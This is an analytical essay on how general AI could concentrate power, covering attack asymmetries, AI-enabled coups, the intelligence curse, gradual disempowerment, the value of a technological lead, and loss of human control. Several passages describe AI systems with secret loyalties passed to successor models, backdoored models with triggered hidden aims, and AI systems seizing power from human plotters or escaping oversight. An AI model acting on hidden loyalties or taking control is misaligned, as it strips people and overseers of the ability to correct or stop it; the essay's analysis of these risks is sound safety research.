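Chess may make intelligence look more useful than it is. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* describes the game as orderly enough for a computer to benefit from trillions of precise calculations. Few business or political problems are like that, because nobody can list all the possible actions or test them in advance.

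Chess may also make intelligence look less useful than it is, because the rules don't let a player who is behind recruit more pieces or persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides. Cortés did roughly that, and ended up with at least 160 times as many allied warriors as the soldiers he had landed with. A general AI system could look for ways to do the same, so how well it would do with few resources depends a lot on whether it can recruit more.

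### Better thinkers or more of them

Several of these objections apply only to the quality of thought. In Cunningham's thought experiment, a rapidly growing digital workforce increases only the quantity of labour, so he thinks Cowen's point about wages doesn't undermine it. Chollet's view that humans are already close to the limits of intelligence doesn't undermine it either, because the digital workers don't need to be cleverer than people. A country with another 20 million ordinary engineers could build far more than before.

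Cunningham used to hold a different objection, about quantity. Companies can already hire people over the internet, often in low-wage countries, but such hiring is a small part of the economy. If online labour were so valuable, companies would presumably buy more of it. He now thinks they buy so little because of the quality of the labour on offer, since many people who do their jobs over the internet earn a lot. That is plausible, but it means that having many digital workers wouldn't be enough. They would also have to be as good as those well-paid people.

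More workers are also a poor substitute for better ones on some problems. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after hearing suggestions from several strong young players. He won, but only after a hard fight of 62 moves. The crowd played far better than its average member because it could often recognise a good suggestion, but it was still weaker than one exceptional player.

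Data, time, physical law and the need for consent remain obstacles whichever way a controller adds intelligence. Consent may even become harder to get, since voters who would tolerate one brilliant machine might object to 20 million ordinary ones that compete for their jobs.

### Building and breaking

Most of these obstacles hinder someone who wants to build something much more than someone who wants to break it. Jones argues that weak links, the tasks production can't do without, slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its harms, because damage to one link can have severe consequences.

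Suppose that production has ten equally important, complementary tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. Output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task done, so if all ten amounts are 1, output is 1.

- If AI makes one task ten times as productive, output is 10 / (9 + 1/10), or 1.10, a gain of 10 per cent.
- If an attack cuts one task to a tenth, output is 10 / (9 + 10), or 0.53, a loss of 47 per cent.
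- If an attack stops one task completely, output falls to zero.

An attacker can also choose which part of a system to target, so defenders have to protect every part. If a system has 100 essential parts and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them do is about 37 per cent (0.99^100).

Someone who wants to shut down a hospital's software also doesn't need anyone's consent, whereas a company that wants to improve it needs a contract, the staff's patience and perhaps a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change relies heavily on the time organisations take to adopt a technology, so it is less reassuring about attackers, who don't have to wait for their victims to adopt anything.

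Destructive leverage therefore doesn't require general AI. Jones's example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which a malicious user could turn against the financial system or a virology laboratory. It would be narrow by the definitions used here, since it might be unable to run a bank, treat a patient or plan a holiday. But it could let one person do harm that now takes a skilled team. The laboratory would be harder to exploit, because anyone who stole its data would still need the practical skills that most of the novices in the biology trial lacked.

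The arithmetic exaggerates the danger where people can find substitutes. A shop whose card reader fails can take cash, and a hospital can, with difficulty, go back to paper for a week. Defenders can also use the same AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, with the advantage of access to their own code. But a repair helps only after somebody installs it, and the owner of an old water pump may not be able to stop the pump to install one.

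## Who would hold the leverage

Unlike an attacker, who needs no one's consent, rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to collect taxes, and workers have to produce something to tax. Company owners similarly depend on their staff. This dependence gives even people without a vote some influence, because they can strike, resign, leak documents or work slowly.

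In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon left office the following year. A machine that always obeyed would have dismissed the prosecutor when first ordered to, with no refusals to cause an outcry.

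Earlier machines reduced the number of people a ruler needed, but some people always remained necessary because no machine could replace whichever group refused to work. A machine gun let a few men do the work of many riflemen, but people still had to fire it, make the ammunition and drive it to the front. A narrow AI that flies a drone replaces the pilot but not the mechanics, who may then have more bargaining power. A general system with capable robots could also do the mechanics' work, and if another group walked out, the controller could have copies of the system learn that group's job too.

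### Four possible controllers

Suppose a hospital uses AI agents to run its pharmacy and send its bills. The hospital chooses the tasks, but the developer can change the underlying model overnight or cut off access. The state can order the developer to do either. If the agents began working towards some other goal and nobody could stop them, the system itself would be in control, regardless of the contract.

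| Controller | How it controls the system | When it gains most leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Holds the model and usually the chips | Customers have no good alternative |
| State | Can use law, taxes and force | AI can replace its officials and soldiers |
| Customers | Choose the tasks and the supplier | Many developers compete for them |
| The system | Acts without effective human control | It no longer needs people to keep it running |

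The developer's position is weaker than it looks as long as the state can send police to its data centres, but it would be much stronger if the police relied on the developer's systems.

### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. This is more than general AI has to be able to do. They identify three risk factors:

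- An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. For example, an army in a hurry might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which comes first when the two conflict.
- An AI system could be secretly loyal, like a spy. If AI did all of a company's development work, its chief executive could have each generation of systems build the same hidden loyalty into the next, until the army deployed one of them.
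- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems, and so be far better than everyone else at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Each of these makes the others more likely. A plotter today has to sound out officers, any of whom might report him. With exclusive access to a good AI adviser, he could ask it which of the army's AI systems would go along with a coup. He wouldn't need all of them, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

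The best reply is that several institutions would have to fail together. An army has good reason to test its weapons for hidden loyalties, and it can buy from several suppliers so that no single company's systems could take over. Rival groups with similar AI can also keep each other in check. Davidson and colleagues recommend such measures and think they could make the risk very low. Even ambitious leaders may accept these limits, because they would also bind rivals and successors. Robot soldiers are also some way off, since no model in the RoboColosseum trials completed a task on a humanoid robot, even after training on demonstrations.

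This reply works best against open loyalty, which judges, journalists and voters can see and oppose. Secret loyalty is harder to guard against. Researchers have already trained models whose aims stay hidden until a trigger appears. This deception is crude and easy to find, but an auditor whose AI is a year out of date may miss deception in a newer model. Buying from several suppliers doesn't help much against exclusive access, because a developer can have that access before any army buys a system.

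### The intelligence curse

Even without staging a coup, leaders may neglect their people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies invest in ordinary people mainly because they get a financial return. An educated worker earns more and so pays more tax, and a company with good salaries attracts better staff. If AI did the work, spending on schools and salaries would no longer bring that return.

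Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring juniors first, then replace staff from the bottom up until only the executives remain. They think some boards might eventually replace the executives too, but call this the most speculative part of their forecast. The state's revenue would then come mostly from a few AI companies, as a rentier state's comes mostly from oil or minerals. Many rentier states have treated their citizens badly, a pattern known as the resource curse.

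But states with similar resources have behaved very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had one autocrat in power for decades. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the tokens AI systems process, says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Oman and Saudi Arabia.

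Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so it had a different reason to share the money. Its national fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. A commenter on the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that the common comparison between Norway and the Congo can't prove that good institutions made the difference, because the countries differ in too many other ways. The objection is fair, but it also applies to using the Congo as proof that resource income ruins a country.

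The main objection to the intelligence curse is that people can vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Voting already achieves a lot for retired people. Most of them no longer produce anything a government can tax, but governments pay them pensions and treat them with great care at election time.

Pensioners do live among workers the state still depends on, and many of those workers are their children and expect pensions of their own. More importantly, a vote has force only if the loser leaves office, and losers leave partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying them. If AI had replaced those officials and soldiers, a leader who lost an election might be able to stay. The intelligence curse is therefore much more dangerous when combined with the loyalty problems that could lead to a coup. In a democracy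 whose army and civil service still obey the law, voters could tax AI companies heavily and share out the money.

Drago and Laine think the curse is avoidable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and later AI that answers directly to individual users. They also want stronger democratic institutions, and better defences against AI catastrophes so that governments have less reason to centralise control. *Position* adds that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

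### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if nobody tried to seize power. People steer economies and governments deliberately, for example by voting and boycotting companies, but also without trying, because these institutions can't run without their work. Most of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. If AI did the work, less of the money would reach ordinary consumers, and companies would have less reason to make what those consumers wanted.

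The same could happen to culture. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them or lost to a less harmful one. If AI systems could sustain and spread such an ideology, it would no longer need healthy followers and might not need any followers.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that fixing one institution can weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people have money but depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their profits from AI to lobby for laws that favour it, as tobacco companies did for cigarettes.

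"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say in what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because companies running AI outbid them for land and energy. The paper says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent disempowerment.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives what may be the strongest reply. If AI systems do what their owners want, people will still own the capital and receive the income from it. If the systems themselves earned money, governments could tax it at over 50 per cent and give it to people. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The post therefore expects power to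 concentrate in a small group, and guesses that total human disempowerment by obedient AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered a similar objection in an interview with Wiblin. He said that competition creates a race to the bottom even if everyone's AI is perfectly loyal. Suppose two owners each have $1 million, which AI invests at a return of 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends half the return. After 50 years the first has $117 million and the second $11.5 million. The second owner is richer than ever, but her share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 per cent to 9. She has lost relative influence, but this will seriously harm her only if both owners want the same scarce land.

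The example supports part of each side's case. Competition can reward whoever spends least on human purposes, even when the machines obey. But the winner is still a person and could stop reinvesting at any time. Kulveit and colleagues also need to explain why no winner would stop, for example because a rival state would conquer any country that slowed down. If a small elite held power, the billions of people outside it would take little comfort from the fact that some humans were still in control.

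Another objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. People have organised against technologies they disliked in the past, and governments have changed course. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists. A bank run works similarly, since customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

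Local opposition to data centres suggests Jedlička is right that people will react. Whether their reaction works may depend on its timing. A general strike is a serious threat while the economy needs the strikers, but much less of one once it doesn't. Early alarm, even if exaggerated, could therefore be more useful than a well-informed protest 20 years later. It could also lead to violence or a bad law, and Jedlička doesn't claim the upheaval would end well.

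### Who keeps the gains

Inventors usually keep very little of the value they create. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators in the United States kept about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices, because competitors copied the innovations.

AI already follows this pattern in some ways. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard falls about threefold each year. At that rate, if the price of computing stayed the same, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $37 million three years later. Open models, which anyone can download and run, have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones. If this continues,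 customers will get most of the benefit, and no developer will be able to charge much more than it costs to run the chips.

General AI could give its developer more leverage than earlier inventions gave their inventors. The world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on labour, so a developer that captured even 2 per cent of that would take in $1 trillion a year. The developer could also use the system instead of selling it. The inventor of a better loom had to sell it to weavers or learn the cloth trade, but someone who controlled digital workers could have them design a drug, run the trials and set up the company that sells it.

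Developers also don't always release their best models right away. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it that June. Comparing open models with released closed ones leaves out this delay, so the gap between what the public can download and what a developer has in-house may be longer than four months. The gap could grow if developers become more worried about misuse.

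Downloading an open model doesn't give a firm the chips to run it. With the same model, a developer with a million chips could run 10,000 times as many digital workers as a firm with 100 chips. Leverage could therefore remain with whoever owns the chips, data centres and power supply, even if the models were free.

Davidson and colleagues think the number of leading developers will probably shrink. They compare AI to a natural monopoly, such as a water network, which costs a lot to set up but little to extend to one more customer. They cite a 2024 estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and the $500 billion Stargate plan to build 20 data centres. Governments might also merge projects for security reasons. So far, the number of developers has grown. In one dataset they cite, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and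 2020, and more than 20 have done so since. They still expect a decline because they find the reasons to expect more developers weaker.

Even cheap AI doesn't benefit everyone equally, because most customers are also workers. An accountant may pay less for legal advice but lose her own clients to the same system. As labour's share of income falls, more of the gains go to people who already own assets. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites research showing that automation can increase wealth inequality for this reason, and a warning that AI could undermine poor countries that have grown by offering cheap labour. Their citizens might get excellent free medical advice but lose their jobs as factories moved to where the robots are.

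Economic gains can also spread while power stays concentrated. Suppose competition gives everyone a cheap, excellent digital assistant, but one government has the only system able to break into any army's computers. Almost all the economic value would go to the public, and innovators might still capture only the 2 per cent or so that Nordhaus estimated. But that government would have a great deal of leverage over everyone else.

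### What a lead is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely a "decisive strategic advantage". Whether a lead in AI could become one depends partly on how fast the technology is improving. If a technology doubles at a steady rate and a follower is always the same time behind, the ratio between leader and follower is:

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

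With a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the leader has twice as much as the follower of whatever the formula measures. For example, it could run twice as many equally capable digital workers.

| Lead | Doubles every year | Doubles every four months | Doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| Four months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| One year | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

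The follower can fall much further behind in digital workers even if its delay in months stays the same. If it remains four months behind while the doubling time shortens from a year to a month, it goes from having 79 per cent as many digital workers as the leader to 6 per cent.

Feedback in AI research could shorten the doubling time in this way. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone brings as much progress as the previous three years, a ninefold speed-up. They compare the resulting gap to the one between GPT-2, which wrote clumsy paragraphs, and ChatGPT. The estimate depends on how much harder it gets to find new ideas, so it may be far too high.

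The doubling time also differs between technologies. Even if the number of robots doubled every year, a four-month lead would give the leader only 26 per cent more of them. A developer could therefore be far ahead in software while its country had hardly more drones and factories than its rivals. The developer would have to turn its software lead into a physical one before the others caught up, or win with software alone, such as by hacking.

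The formula also leaves out much of what people and states do about a lead:

- Theft can end it in a day. A rival that steals the leader's model is no longer behind in software, though it still needs enough chips to run it.
- Imitation shortens it, because a follower that knows a method works can avoid the leader's failed experiments.
- Alliances add up. If the leader has twice as much as each rival, any three rivals together have more than the leader. If it has 16 times as much, they would need at least 17 members.
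- Deterrence doesn't require equality. A state with a few dozen nuclear missiles that could survive an attack can threaten terrible damage to a much stronger enemy.

The early nuclear age is a useful comparison. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and had no nuclear rival until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Four years would be an enormous lead in AI, but the United States did not take over the world. At first it had few bombs, many of its people were tired of war, and Soviet spies were helping to end the monopoly. The first two problems might constrain somebody with a general AI less, because copies are quick to make and don't get tired of war. Stealing a model would be at least as serious as stealing bomb designs, because a thief with suitable computers could use it immediately.

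A leader could also gain dominance without fighting. If a country had a quarter of the world's output and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, its share would reach 77 per cent after ten years. An AI company could in principle outgrow its own government in the same way, without breaking any laws. Davidson and colleagues mention this but leave it out of their analysis. A government that foresaw this could tax the company, break it up or take it over, if it acted while its police and soldiers still obeyed it and not the company.

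Attempts to catch up can be dangerous. If a country believes that its rival will soon be 16 times as powerful, it has a reason to sabotage the rival's data centres before that happens. The leader also has a reason to sabotage the follower, because its lead might not last. Uncertainty about the size of the lead could therefore cause a war that neither side would have started if it had known how large the lead was.

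### If human control fails

The same leverage would pass to the system if people lost control of it. A workforce of millions that doesn't strike, resign or need human supervisors is useful to a developer or a state, but those same traits would make it hard to stop if it pursued goals nobody had chosen.

A human attempt to seize power could make an AI takeover more likely. A plotter who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would also remove the people who might notice that the AI was not really obeying him. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that such a coup could succeed at first, but that the AI systems could later seize power from the plotter. A commenter on the paper's forum version therefore thinks a human coup would make it very easy for such systems to take power.

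People could also lose control without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and that some systems might effectively own themselves. A company's board might still meet every month and approve decisions it could not understand or replace. It would then be hard to say when control had passed to the AI system, and the board might not notice that it had.

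The system would face many of the same obstacles as a human controller. It would need chips, electricity and repairs, and for now people supply all three. Workers at a power station could cut off a data centre, though the system might pay or persuade others to keep the data centre running, or have copies elsewhere. Human workers would provide less protection as robots learned to maintain power stations and build chips, and a human controller would also want robots to learn this work.
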